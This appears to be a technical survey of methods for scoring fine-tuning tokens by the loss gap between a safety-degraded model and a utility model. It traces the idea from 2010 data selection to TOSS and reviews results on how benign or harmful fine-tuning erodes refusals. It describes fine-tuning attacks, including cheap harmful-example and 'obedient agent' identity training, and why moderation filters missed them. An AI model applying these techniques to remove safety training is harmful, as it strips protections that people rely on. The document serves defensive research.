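# Scoring training tokens by the loss gap between a safety-degraded model and a utility model

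## Token loss, fine-tuning and the loss of safety training

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller collection of examples to teach it a particular task, subject or tone. Companies use it to turn a general chat model into a specialized one, such as a support assistant or a tutor. The original model has usually gone through safety training, which teaches it to refuse requests for help with crime, violence and similar harms. Fine-tuning can weaken this tendency to refuse, even when the examples contain nothing harmful.

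Dolly is a set of more than 15,000 instructions and answers released by the data company Databricks. Thousands of Databricks employees wrote the entries, according to *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), and these are ordinary tasks such as summaries, brainstorming lists and factual questions. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Dolly and tested it on 330 harmful requests before and after. The share of requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from 4.5 percent to 23.9 percent after one pass through the dataset.

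The loss-gap method searches such data for damaging tokens before training starts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced it as TOSS in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*. It runs every token of the answers through two extra models, one fine-tuned on harmful answers and the other on good examples of the intended task, and excludes from training the tokens that the first model predicts much better than the second.

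### Tokens and their loss

Tokens are words or pieces of words. Model families split text differently, so "malware" may be one token for one model and "mal" plus "ware" for another. Given all the tokens so far, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats. To score existing text, a program feeds it to the model and looks up, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next.

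Per-token loss is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model assigned to the token. A token predicted with certainty has a loss of 0. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. Each halving of the probability adds 0.69.

A token has low loss when the model gave it high probability, whether or not the token is true, useful or decent. A model trained on harmful answers will therefore have low loss on harmful answers, which is why it might serve as a detector. Loss also depends on the preceding text. For a safety-trained model, "Sure" as the first word of a reply has low loss after a request for a pancake recipe and high loss after a request for a bomb recipe.

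### Fine-tuning, adapters and masking

The data for supervised fine-tuning come as pairs, an instruction x and a response y. Training adjusts the model's weights, written θ, to lower the average per-token loss over all the response tokens in the set:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sum_i n_i}\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}-\ln P(y_{i,j}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,j-1};\,\theta)$$

Here n_i is the number of tokens in the i-th response and y_{i,j} is its j-th token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so lowering the summed loss makes the whole response more probable. Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.01. Their losses are 0.69, 0.11 and 4.61, and the average is 1.80. The third token accounts for about 85% of the total loss and causes most of the change to the weights. A token that already has a high probability, like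 the second, changes the weights little.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices for each chosen layer, whose product is added to that layer's weights. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) adapted three small models this way, training between 0.24 and 0.41 percent of each model's parameters.

Loss masking keeps a token in the text but leaves its loss out of the sum. Ordinary fine-tuning already masks the instruction, so the model receives it as context but isn't trained to produce it. TOSS extends this to selected response tokens by multiplying each token's loss by 1 (keep) or 0 (mask). Masking the third token in the example above lowers the response's total loss from 5.40 to 0.80. The masked token remains as context for later tokens, so the model still learns how to continue after it. If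 the token were deleted from the text instead, every later prediction would be based on a broken sentence.

### How to tell that safety training has weakened

Safety training mostly uses the same methods as other fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune a model on demonstrations of good behaviour, including refusals, and then train it on human preferences between answers, using either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. The resulting model tends to refuse harmful requests, and evaluators measure this tendency by giving it such requests.

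The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. A second language model usually judges the answers. The requests often come from HEx-PHI or HarmBench. HEx-PHI grew out of 330 requests that Qi and colleagues wrote from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI, 30 for each of 11 prohibited categories. HarmBench, from 2024, covers several kinds of harmful request, and studies often use its 200 "standard" behaviours.

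Attack success rates from different papers are less comparable than they look because the papers define success differently. When a judge scores replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), Wu and colleagues count a 4 or a 5 as a success, while Qi and colleagues report only the share of 5s. Other papers use no judge and search the reply for stock refusal phrases, which takes little compute but can produce serious errors. Paramkusham found that a phrase detector had missed refusals because they contained curly apostrophes. This inflated one Llama model's attack success rate several-fold and made its safety appear to have collapsed when it had not.

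The other common measure is the win rate, and the main TOSS results are win rates. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, here GPT-4o, picks the tested model's answer over a comparison model's. In an example from Li and colleagues, the prompt asks for a plan to traffic people, and the model that refuses wins over the one that begins listing steps. Their comparison model had standard fine-tuning on the whole dataset, so standard fine-tuning scores 50% by definition.

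A win rate is therefore relative and does not measure how often a model is unsafe. Suppose the judge always prefers a refusal and splits ties evenly. In one experiment, the comparison model complies with 90 of 100 harmful requests, and the tested model complies with only 60 of those 90. The tested model wins 30 comparisons outright and half of the 70 ties, for a win rate of 65 percent. In another experiment, the comparison model complies with 30 of 100 requests and the tested model with none, which also gives 30 wins, 70 ties and a win rate of 65 percent. The tested model's attack success rate is 60 percent in the first experiment and zero in the second. Wu and colleagues also report win rates, but for usefulness and against the model before fine-tuning, so a win rate of 60 in their work does not mean the same thing as a 60 in the TOSS paper.

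### The 2023 finding

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, which let them change only the number of passes over the data, and Llama-2-7b-Chat directly, updating all its weights. GPT-4 scored the answers to the 330 requests. The table gives the percentage of requests whose answers received the worst score, before and after fine-tuning.

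| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

(The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation.)

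The first two rows describe a cheap attack. Training on ten examples cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's interface, and for Llama-2 it took five weight updates. The third row uses examples with no toxic content. They teach the model a new identity, an "absolutely obedient agent", and have it carry out innocent requests after a servile preamble.

The last two rows involve no attack. Alpaca is a set of some 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, and it was a standard choice for this kind of training. The damage is much smaller than with harmful examples, but an honest customer would cause it by accident and might never notice. Qi and colleagues imagine a chatbot for high-school students whose makers trust the original safety training and do not retest it. The risk was realistic, since OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered customers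 fine-tuning or had announced plans to, according to a policy brief on the paper from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

The paper suggests two possible reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety training, but does not decide between them. The model may forget its safety training as new training overwrites it, or helpfulness and harmlessness may be in tension, so that training on purely helpful data favors helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness. On Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes generally did more damage to safety.

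Screening the data for harmful content was only partly effective. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21 of the 100 harmful answers used in the attack. GPT-4, prompted as a judge, flagged all 100, but no moderation system the researchers tried, including GPT-4, flagged the obedient-agent examples.

### Newer models

These models are old, but better safety training has not reliably fixed the problem. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from models aligned by supervised fine-tuning or DPO, with attack success rates near zero on HEx-PHI. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples raised the rate to as much as 85.7 percent. In their control experiment, accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10 percent, so the models had not simply stopped working.

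Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with LoRA. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 32.1 percent for Qwen3-4B, 24.2 percent for Gemma 3 12B and 62.0 percent for Phi-3-medium. Dolly gave slightly higher rates for all three. These are rates after fine-tuning, not increases over the original models, but another of their experiments suggests that the fine-tuning data accounts for most of their size. Phi-3-medium scored 2.7 percent after fine-tuning on mathematics problems with a random fifth of the examples removed, so it is very unlikely to have started anywhere near 62 percent.

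Other groups see much less damage. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B on 1,000 ordinary examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, as a control for a different experiment. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, average harmfulness was between 1.00 and 1.13 on the 1-to-5 scale, close to perfect refusal. Alpaca therefore seriously harmed Qwen3-4B's safety in one laboratory but barely affected it in another. The second laboratory used a small sample of the data, and its training settings and scoring also differed. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

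Medical fine-tuning has equally uneven effects on safety. Paramkusham adapted models of one to three billion parameters to medicine, law and finance, and the attack success rate of the safety-aligned ones rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, with a worst case of 10.3 points for Gemma-2 2B on healthcare. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports attack success rates of 33 to 38 percent on three test sets for the larger Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on medical exam questions, though plain LoRA is the baseline that the paper's own defence has to beat. Among released medical models, *JMedEthicBench* (2026) scored one derivative of Qwen3-8B at 4.50 for safety against 5.60 for its parent, and a derivative of Qwen3-32B at 4.85 against 6.40. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that safety fell in three medical model families and rose consistently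 in a fourth.

Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can erode safety training, but a developer cannot predict by how much from the data's appearance. This is a reason to inspect the data more closely, either by filtering out whole examples or by scoring single tokens. However, a result from Guo and colleagues suggests that both approaches may help less than hoped. They trained on benign examples whose weight updates most opposed safety training, on examples whose updates opposed it least, and on random examples. All three subsets damaged safety to a comparable degree. If that holds generally, the damage does not come from just a few bad examples, and a method that discards part of the data must be shown to work better than discarding the same amount at random.

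## 2010 to 2025: choosing training text by comparing two language models

The idea of scoring text with two models comes from machine translation. Translation systems of the time produced many candidate translations of a sentence and used a language model of the target language to help pick the most natural one. A 4-gram model, for example, estimated a word's probability by counting how often it followed the previous three words in the training text. More text made the counts more reliable, but only if it resembled what the system had to translate. Developers typically had a little such in-domain text and a huge general pool, and had to decide which parts of the pool to add.

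Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, trained one model on the in-domain text I and another on a random sample of the pool N. They then gave every sentence s in the pool the score

$$\text{score}(s)=H_I(s)-H_N(s)$$

and kept the sentences that scored below a threshold. H is the cross-entropy per word, which is the average per-token loss of the sentence under that model. A low score means that the in-domain model predicted the sentence better than the pool model did. TOSS does the same subtraction token by token, with the utility model in place of the in-domain model and the safety-degraded model in place of the pool model.

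### Why the difference finds in-domain text

Suppose the pool contains a hidden part, N_I, that follows the same distribution as the in-domain text. The sentences worth selecting are those most likely to belong to it. Bayes' rule gives this probability:

$$P(N_I\mid s,N)=\frac{P(s\mid N_I)\,P(N_I\mid N)}{P(s\mid N)}=\frac{P(s\mid I)\,P(N_I\mid N)}{P(s\mid N)}$$

The second step holds because I and N_I have the same distribution. P(N_I | N), the share of the pool that is in-domain, is unknown but the same for every sentence, so it doesn't affect their order. The order depends only on the ratio P(s | I) / P(s | N), whose logarithm is the sentence's total loss under the pool model minus its total loss under the in-domain model. Ranking sentences by the odds that they are in-domain gives the same order, since odds rise with probability.

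As an example, take a pool of news in which one sentence in a hundred is parliamentary, and two three-word sentences with invented probabilities.

| | "Parliament rejects amendment" | "He said so" |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, in-domain model | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Word probabilities, pool model | 0.1, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average loss, in-domain model | 2.30 | 0.77 |
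| Average loss, pool model | 3.61 | 0.69 |
| Score | −1.30 | +0.07 |
| Ratio of sentence probabilities | 50 | 0.8 |
| Probability of being in-domain | 50% | 0.8% |

Scoring by the in-domain model alone would favor "He said so", which has a much lower loss because it is easy to predict in any kind of English. Subtracting the pool model's loss corrects for this, so the score reflects what is particular to parliamentary text.

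The derivation uses true probabilities, but the score uses two models' estimates, so each model has to be close to the distribution it represents. An in-domain model trained on too little text will give low probabilities to some words the domain uses, and sentences containing those words will get worse scores than they should. Moore and Lewis made the two models comparable by training each on about 48 million tokens with the same restricted vocabulary. This should make the models' errors more alike, and shared errors cancel in the subtraction, but it doesn't make either model accurate.

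They also departed from Bayes' rule by averaging the loss over the words of a sentence, whereas the derivation calls for the total loss. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the log of the probability ratio without averaging depended almost entirely on sentence length (a correlation of −0.92), and selecting by it was not significantly better than selecting at random. This is probably because most sentences in a news archive are not parliamentary, so nearly every additional word lowers the score, and very short sentences rank near the top because they contain little evidence either way. With averaging, the correlation with length was 0.04.

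Scoring single tokens avoids this problem because every item then has the same length. Token probabilities multiply, so the log of a sentence's probability ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. The difference between a token's losses under the two models is therefore its contribution to the evidence about where the sentence came from.

Moore and Lewis selected text from Gigaword, a news archive of 3.4 billion tokens, to train language models of European Parliament proceedings. They measured perplexity on held-out proceedings. Perplexity is e raised to the average per-token loss, so lower is better. A model built from all of Gigaword had a perplexity of 135, and random subsets always did worse. Selecting by the in-domain model's loss alone lowered perplexity to 124 with 36% of the archive. An older method, which measured how removing a sentence changed the fit to the in-domain text,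 reached 111 with 21%. Selecting by the difference between the two losses reached 101 with less than 7%.

That is a large improvement in prediction from a small part of the data. The paper did not test whether translations improved.

### Axelrod's objections

The method became standard in machine translation. Axelrod (2017), in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, said it was effective and needed little computation, but raised three objections to its structure.

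One problem is that the subtraction treats the two collections as opposites. It counts a sentence as good if the in-domain model predicts it well, and as irrelevant if the pool model does. But the pool is unsorted text, and much of it may be what the developer wants. The more alike the two collections are, the more the losses cancel. If both come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero and the sentences can't be ranked.

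A set of sentences can have a low loss under the in-domain model and still not be useful for modelling the domain. Ten thousand near-copies of one typical sentence would all score well, but add almost nothing after the first few. The method scores each sentence alone, so it cannot detect repetition or ensure that the selected text covers the domain's vocabulary.

The remaining objection is that the method does not determine how much text to select. The developer has to try several thresholds, train a system on each selection and keep the threshold that gives the best result. That threshold does not transfer to the next project, because the scores are relative to two particular models and lose their meaning if either one changes. TOSS requires the same choice for its discard ratio.

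Axelrod's alternative starts from an empty or small collection and adds sentences one at a time. At each step it asks how much a candidate sentence would change the cross-entropy of the in-domain text, measured with a very simple model that only counts the words selected so far. The change has two parts:

$$\Delta H=\underbrace{\log\frac{W_n+w_{n+1}}{W_n}}_{\text{penalty}}+\underbrace{\sum_v \frac{C_R(v)}{W_R}\log\frac{C_n(v)}{C_n(v)+c_{n+1}(v)}}_{\text{gain}}$$

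W_n is the number of words selected so far, and w_{n+1} is the number in the candidate. C_n(v) and c_{n+1}(v) count how often the word v occurs in the selection and in the candidate. C_R(v)/W_R is the word's share of the in-domain text. The penalty is positive and grows with the candidate's length. The gain is negative and is largest in magnitude for words that are common in the domain but still rare in the selection.

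If a word makes up 1% of the in-domain text and has occurred once in the selection so far, another occurrence contributes a gain of 0.01 × ln(1/2), or −0.0069. If it has occurred 100 times, the gain is only −0.0001. When 10,000 words have been selected, a ten-word sentence carries a penalty of 0.0010, so this word alone justifies adding the sentence in the first case but not in the second. Selection stops when the best available change becomes positive and stays positive.

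This replaces a fixed ranking with one that depends on what has already been selected, and it provides a stopping point without a search over thresholds. Computing the change for every remaining sentence at every step would take too long, so Axelrod's program finds the word with the largest possible gain and considers only sentences that contain it.

The 2017 paper contains no experiments. Santamaría and Axelrod (2019) tested its method in *Data Selection with Cluster-Based Language Difference Models and Cynical Selection*, using 218,000 sentence pairs from TED talks as the in-domain text and a pool of 17.6 million German-English pairs. After two million selected sentences, the perplexity of the German in-domain text was 193 with the 2017 method and 289 with the original Moore-Lewis score. After one million, the 2017 method left 85% fewer in-domain words missing from the selected text than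 Moore-Lewis did. Moore-Lewis also selected unusually short sentences, even though its score averages over length.

The benefit for translation was much smaller. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, the new method scored 28.6 against 28.1 for Moore-Lewis after six million sentences. In a stronger translation system with an additional language model, the scores were 29.7 and 29.6. Santamaría and Axelrod also tested a version that kept the subtraction but replaced each word with a label for its word class and a mark showing how much more common the word was in the talks than in the pool. This version did about as well as the new method, so part of Moore-Lewis's weakness came from its models rather than from subtracting their scores.

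An earlier comparison fits the objection about similar collections fairly well. *Exploiting Out-of-Domain Data Sources for Dialectal Arabic Statistical Machine Translation* (Kirchhoff, Zhao and Wang, 2015) compared the Moore-Lewis score with a method that, like Axelrod's, gives less weight to material the selection already contains. When each method selected a tenth of a training set that was already all Iraqi Arabic, BLEU for translation into English was 30.2 with the Moore-Lewis score and 32.3 with the other method. Training on the whole set gave 32.5. When the methods selected from corpora of other Arabic varieties, their results were within about 0.1 points of each other. Kirchhoff and colleagues attributed the first result to redundancy, but cancelling scores would also produce it.

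### Rho-1: the same difference for single tokens

By 2024, researchers were usually filtering web data to train large language models, rather than text to train translation systems. Even good web pages contain tokens that are useless for training, such as dates, navigation text and typing errors. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) kept the pages whole and chose which tokens to train on.

When a small model, TinyLlama, was trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, only 26% of tokens showed a clear fall in loss. Another 51% had a low loss from the start, 11% kept a high loss, and 12% had a loss that rose. Most of the training went to tokens that the model had already learned or was not going to learn.

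Their rule needs a reference model trained on a smaller, high-quality collection. During the main training, each token t gets an "excess loss", which is its loss under the model being trained minus its loss under the reference model:

$$\text{excess}(t)=\text{loss}_{\text{current}}(t)-\text{loss}_{\text{reference}}(t)$$

In each batch, the training loss includes only the k% of tokens with the highest excess loss. A token that both models predict easily has an excess loss near zero, and so does a random digit that neither can predict. The remaining tokens are those the current model still gets wrong and the reference model gets right.

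Rho-1's excess loss is the Moore-Lewis score with its sign reversed and the reference model serving as the in-domain model. Rho-1 compares the reference model with the model in training, rather than with a fixed model of the pool as Moore and Lewis did, so the scores change as the model learns. Once the model has learned a token, that token's excess loss falls and Rho-1 selects other tokens instead. This answers part of Axelrod's objection about redundancy, since what the model has already learned affects what it trains on next. The share of tokens selected, k, must still be found by trial, and about 60% worked best for the small model.

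For mathematics, the reference model trained on half a billion curated tokens, many of them written by GPT models. With token selection, TinyLlama then trained on the 15 billion tokens of web text and averaged 38.1% accuracy on nine mathematics tests, compared with 21.6% when it trained on every token. Mistral-7B averaged 66.2% with selection and 55.8% without it. DeepSeekMath-7B, which had trained on 500 billion tokens, scored 68.4%. On general text, selection raised TinyLlama's average over 15 tests by 6.8 points.

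Most of Rho-1's improvement seems to have depended on the curated data behind its reference model, not just on discarding bad tokens. Rho-1 used those data indirectly to choose tokens, while the baseline never had access to them. When the researchers instead trained the reference model on the same web text that they were filtering, the gain for TinyLlama fell from 16.5 points to 2.4, or 3.3 when they added a filter based on the reference model's uncertainty. These averages cover only six tests, so the comparison is not exact. Rho-1's advantage also narrowed after fine-tuning on mathematics problems with tool use, to 6.2 points for the small model and 2.7 for the larger one.

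### Does it work for fine-tuning?

There is less to gain from discarding tokens in fine-tuning data, because they are smaller and usually cleaner than web text. In *Token Cleaning*, Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) used excess loss to select tokens from a pool of 50,000 instructions and answers, keeping 60% of the tokens by default. They compared the original model with a reference model that they had fine-tuned on part of the data. One variant leaves both models fixed and ranks all tokens in the pool together, so one answer may lose most of its tokens while another loses none. The other splits the pool into five parts and updates the reference model as it works through them.

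Two papers with rival methods have since rerun both Rho-1 and Token Cleaning. *ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four models on 50,000 general instructions and averaged their scores on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models on mathematics problems and measured their accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. In the table, "Random" means masking randomly chosen tokens.

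| Model | Test | All tokens | Random | Rho-1 | Token Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ten general tests | 50.4 | 49.8 | 51.7 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ten general tests | 57.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ten general tests | 59.7 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 58.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Ten general tests | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 16.7 | 11.3 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
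| Gemma-3-4B | MATH | 22.9 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MATH | 49.4 | 45.8 | 47.3 | 48.1 |

These gains are much smaller than the 16-point gain in pretraining. On the general tests, both methods raise the Llama models' scores by about one and a half points, barely change the larger Qwen model's score and lower the smaller one's, where Rho-1 does worse than random masking. Most of the 3B Llama model's average improvement under Rho-1 comes from an 11-point rise on one test of question answering in many languages.

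On MATH, both methods clearly beat random masking, so the loss difference picks out tokens that matter for the task. But training on all the tokens still scores higher in five of the six comparisons, and Rho-1 leads by less than 0.1 points in the sixth. The researchers had an interest in their own methods scoring higher. However, Qin and colleagues used the released code and reported the better of Token Cleaning's two variants, and Wu, Chen and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each method.

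The second set of experiments also measured how much general ability the models lost. Before fine-tuning on mathematics, Gemma-3-4B averaged 50.3 on four general tests. Its average fell to 44.5 after fine-tuning on all tokens, 50.1 with Rho-1 and 45.8 with random masking. Masking the right tokens can evidently protect abilities that a model already has, which a safety method also needs to do. Llama-3.2-3B gave a less encouraging result. Its average fell from 45.5 to 40.8 with all tokens, 44.9 with Rho-1 and 45.3 with random masking. Because random masking did slightly better than Rho-1, training on fewer tokens explains the whole benefit for that model.

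Qin and colleagues object to using a reference model because training one takes time and, as *Token Cleaning* had also found, the selection is only as good as the model behind it. They add that loss does not measure meaning, so a common filler word and a word on which the whole answer depends can have the same excess loss. Their method compares the current model with an earlier version of itself and gives extra weight to response tokens that attend strongly to the instruction. It had the highest average on all four of their models, beating the better of the two older methods by 0.3 to 1.7 points.

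### Reference models trained on bad text

The reference models described so far represent text that a developer wants. Before Rho-1, researchers had also trained one on text they wanted to exclude. In *Perplexed by Quality* (2022), Jansen and colleagues trained a small language model only on adult and harmful text, then filtered multilingual web data by keeping the pages on which the model's perplexity was high. Because this score comes from a single model, it has the same weakness as the in-domain score that Moore and Lewis improved on in 2010. It cannot distinguish text that resembles the harmful collection from text that is easy to predict in any context, since both can have low perplexity.

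DExperts (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares two models to control text generation rather than to select training data. An "expert" is fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. For each possible next token, the method subtracts the anti-expert's raw score from the expert's and adds a multiple of the difference to the raw score of a third model, which generates the text. Tokens become less likely if the anti-expert scores them higher than the expert does. Later work on contrastive decoding used the same subtraction with a strong and a weak model.

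Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) applied such a pair of models to training data in *Critical Tokens Matter*. Of the earlier methods, theirs is the closest in structure to the loss-gap method. They studied mathematical reasoning and began by observing that a wrong solution often has a point after which the model can't recover. In one of their examples, the model writes "owed" where "paid" would have kept the solution on track, and then never reaches the right answer.

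To find these points, they took a wrong solution and let the model complete it 64 times from each position. A critical token is the first one after which no completion is correct, provided fewer than 5% are correct from every later position. They found one in every wrong solution they examined from the MATH training problems, and in 99 out of 100 from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When they forced the model to choose a different token at that position, about 30% of attempts succeeded, and more than 90% of problems had at least one success in 64 attempts.

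People reading the solutions marked a token other than the critical one as the error in 65% of the GSM8K cases and 87% of the MATH cases. The token that sends a text in the wrong direction can look harmless, so inspecting the words will often miss it.

Sampling 64 completions from every position is far too expensive for a whole dataset. The cheaper method, contrastive estimation, starts by sampling 64 solutions to each training problem and sorting them by whether the final answer is right. One copy of the model then trains on a correct solution to each problem, and another trains on wrong solutions that end in the most common wrong answers. Each token y_t of a wrong solution receives a score s_t from the probabilities under the correct model, P^p, and the incorrect model, P^n:

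$$\log s_t=(1+\beta)\log P^p(y_t)-\beta\log P^n(y_t)-\log Z$$

Both probabilities depend on the problem and the preceding tokens. Z scales the scores so that they add up to 1 across all possible next tokens, and the experiments used β = 1. A token with a low s_t is probably critical.

The formula is not quite a loss difference. Rearranged, it reads

$$\log s_t=\log P^p(y_t)+\beta\left[\log P^p(y_t)-\log P^n(y_t)\right]-\log Z$$

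The bracket is the difference between the token's losses under the two models, and the term in front of it is the correct model's log-probability. That extra term matters for rare words. Leaving Z aside, a token with probability 0.1 under the correct model and 0.8 under the incorrect one scores 0.1²/0.8, or 0.0125. A token with probability 0.01 under both models scores 0.01, and this lower score makes it look slightly more critical even though the models agree on it. A plain loss difference would be 2.08 for the first token and zero for the second.

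The researchers used the scores in DPO. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of the whole worse answer in each pair, including the many tokens it shares with correct solutions. Their version weights each token of the wrong solution by 1 − s_t, so the critical tokens receive most of the push. Averaged across two Llama-3 models and DeepSeek-math-7B, accuracy on GSM8K was 77.2%, compared with 67.0% before training and 75.4% for the best competing method. On 500 problems from MATH, it was 33.4%, compared with 30.1% and 32.3%. The gains over the best competing method are consistent but modest. They are indirect evidence for the scores, because they show that training with the scores helps but don't measure how often the scores find the same tokens as the sampling test.

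This setting was also unusually favorable to comparing two models. Both learned from solutions to the same problems, written by the same original model, so their training data were similar in subject and style and differed mainly in correctness. Solutions could be labeled automatically by their final answers, and the method scored tokens only in solutions already known to be wrong. A customer's fine-tuning data have no such labels, and most of the answers have nothing visibly wrong with them.

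## 2023 to early 2026: from unsafe examples to unsafe tokens

The moderation tools of 2023 rated text by how it reads, so they missed examples that look harmless but weaken a model's refusals. Researchers then began to score examples by their effect on the model and drop the worst ones before fine-tuning. These scores found damaging examples in ordinary data, but removing those examples helped less than expected. By early 2026, several groups were working with parts of answers or single tokens instead of whole examples.

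### Scoring whole examples

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for ordinary examples that change a model in the same direction as harmful ones. Their main tool is the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast an example's loss rises as that weight increases. Training on an example z moves the weights a small step against its gradient. With learning rate η, one step lowers the loss on another example z′ by approximately

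$$\ell(z')_{\text{before}}-\ell(z')_{\text{after}}\approx \eta\,\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(z')$$

If z′ is a harmful answer and the product is large and positive, training on z makes the harmful answer more probable, even if z is a recipe or a multiplication problem. He et al. averaged the gradients of ten harmful answers, then did the same for refusals of the same ten requests. A candidate's score is the product of its gradient with the harmful average minus the product of its gradient with the refusal average.

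The ranking worked only with the subtraction. They tested it by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on either the 100 highest-ranked or the 100 lowest-ranked examples from Dolly. Using the harmful average alone reversed the ranking, and the attack success rate was 4.9 percent for the top 100 and 47.9 percent for the bottom 100. With both averages, it was 53.3 percent for the top 100 and 17.5 percent for the bottom 100. Random examples gave 8.2 percent, so even the corrected ranking left some damaging examples among those it ranked safest.

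A simpler version of the method compares hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads a token. It selects examples whose final hidden state resembles that of a harmful example. On Alpaca, 100 examples chosen this way gave an attack success rate of 71.0 percent, versus 13.0 percent for random examples and 65.8 percent for 100 openly harmful ones. The most damaging examples were mostly lists and mathematics.

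*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF; Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also compares hidden states, but first looks for the layer that most affects refusals. It scales each layer's weights up and down by 10 or 20 percent and measures how the number of refusals changes on harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. In Llama 3 and 3.1, the thirteenth layer had the largest effect. An example's score is the similarity of its hidden state at the chosen layer to the average for harmful answers, minus its similarity to the average for refusals. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate on HarmBench from 3.5 to 39.0 percent, while fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples raised it to 18.5 percent.

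Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, train a ranker instead of using a fixed formula. The ranker gives example i a weight σ_i, and training it means solving one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(\theta^*(\omega);z_i^{\text{safe}})\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(\theta;z_i)$$

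The inner problem is to fine-tune the model on the weighted data. The outer problem is to adjust the ranker's parameters, ω, so that the fine-tuned model has a low loss on a separate set of safe answers.

To solve this, the full algorithm trains two copies of the model, one on the weighted data alone and one on the weighted data plus the safe answers. An example loses weight if its loss is higher under the copy that also trains on safe answers, because fitting those answers made the example harder to fit. SEAL is therefore a loss-gap method, but it scores whole examples rather than tokens. The experiments used a version that needs less compute, which drops the copy trained on the weighted data alone and treats its loss as zero. An example can then lose weight just for being hard to predict.

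The main test data combined 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 potentially harmful ones, a mixture that TOSS later reused. SEAL discarded 20 percent of the examples, so a perfect ranking could have removed all the potentially harmful ones. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SEAL's win rate against standard fine-tuning on HEx-PHI was 69.3 percent, compared with 56.3 percent when a random 20 percent of the examples were discarded.

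### Removing the worst examples

Training a model only on the highest-scoring examples tests whether a score finds damaging data, but not whether the remaining data are safe. Li, Li and colleagues also ran the more practical experiment, in which they removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples from datasets of code, medical questions and mathematics. Across three models, the attack success rate was on average 2.7 percentage points lower with LARF than with random removal. The largest reduction was 6 points, and the reduction on mathematics was always below 1 point. Task scores barely changed.

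These small gains are less surprising given that 1,000 random Alpaca examples had already raised the attack success rate from 3.5 to 18.5 percent. Much of the loss of safety evidently comes from examples that no filter would rank near the top.

SEAL's advantage over random selection also depends on the setting. When Shen and colleagues kept 20 percent of the mixed data for another model, Merlinite-7B, random selection improved the average safety win rate by 15.2 points and SEAL improved it by 14.2 or 14.5, depending on the model used to train the ranker. With a dataset that contained no harmful examples, SEAL scored 52.6 on HEx-PHI and random selection scored 53.5.

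Guo and colleagues found that benign examples did comparable damage whether their updates opposed safety training strongly or weakly. This conflicts with the experiments by He and colleagues, in which the ranking mattered a great deal on Alpaca. The top 100 examples by gradient score gave an attack success rate of 66.5 percent, and the bottom 100 gave 3.8 percent. The two groups used different models and scores, so either result may fail to generalize.

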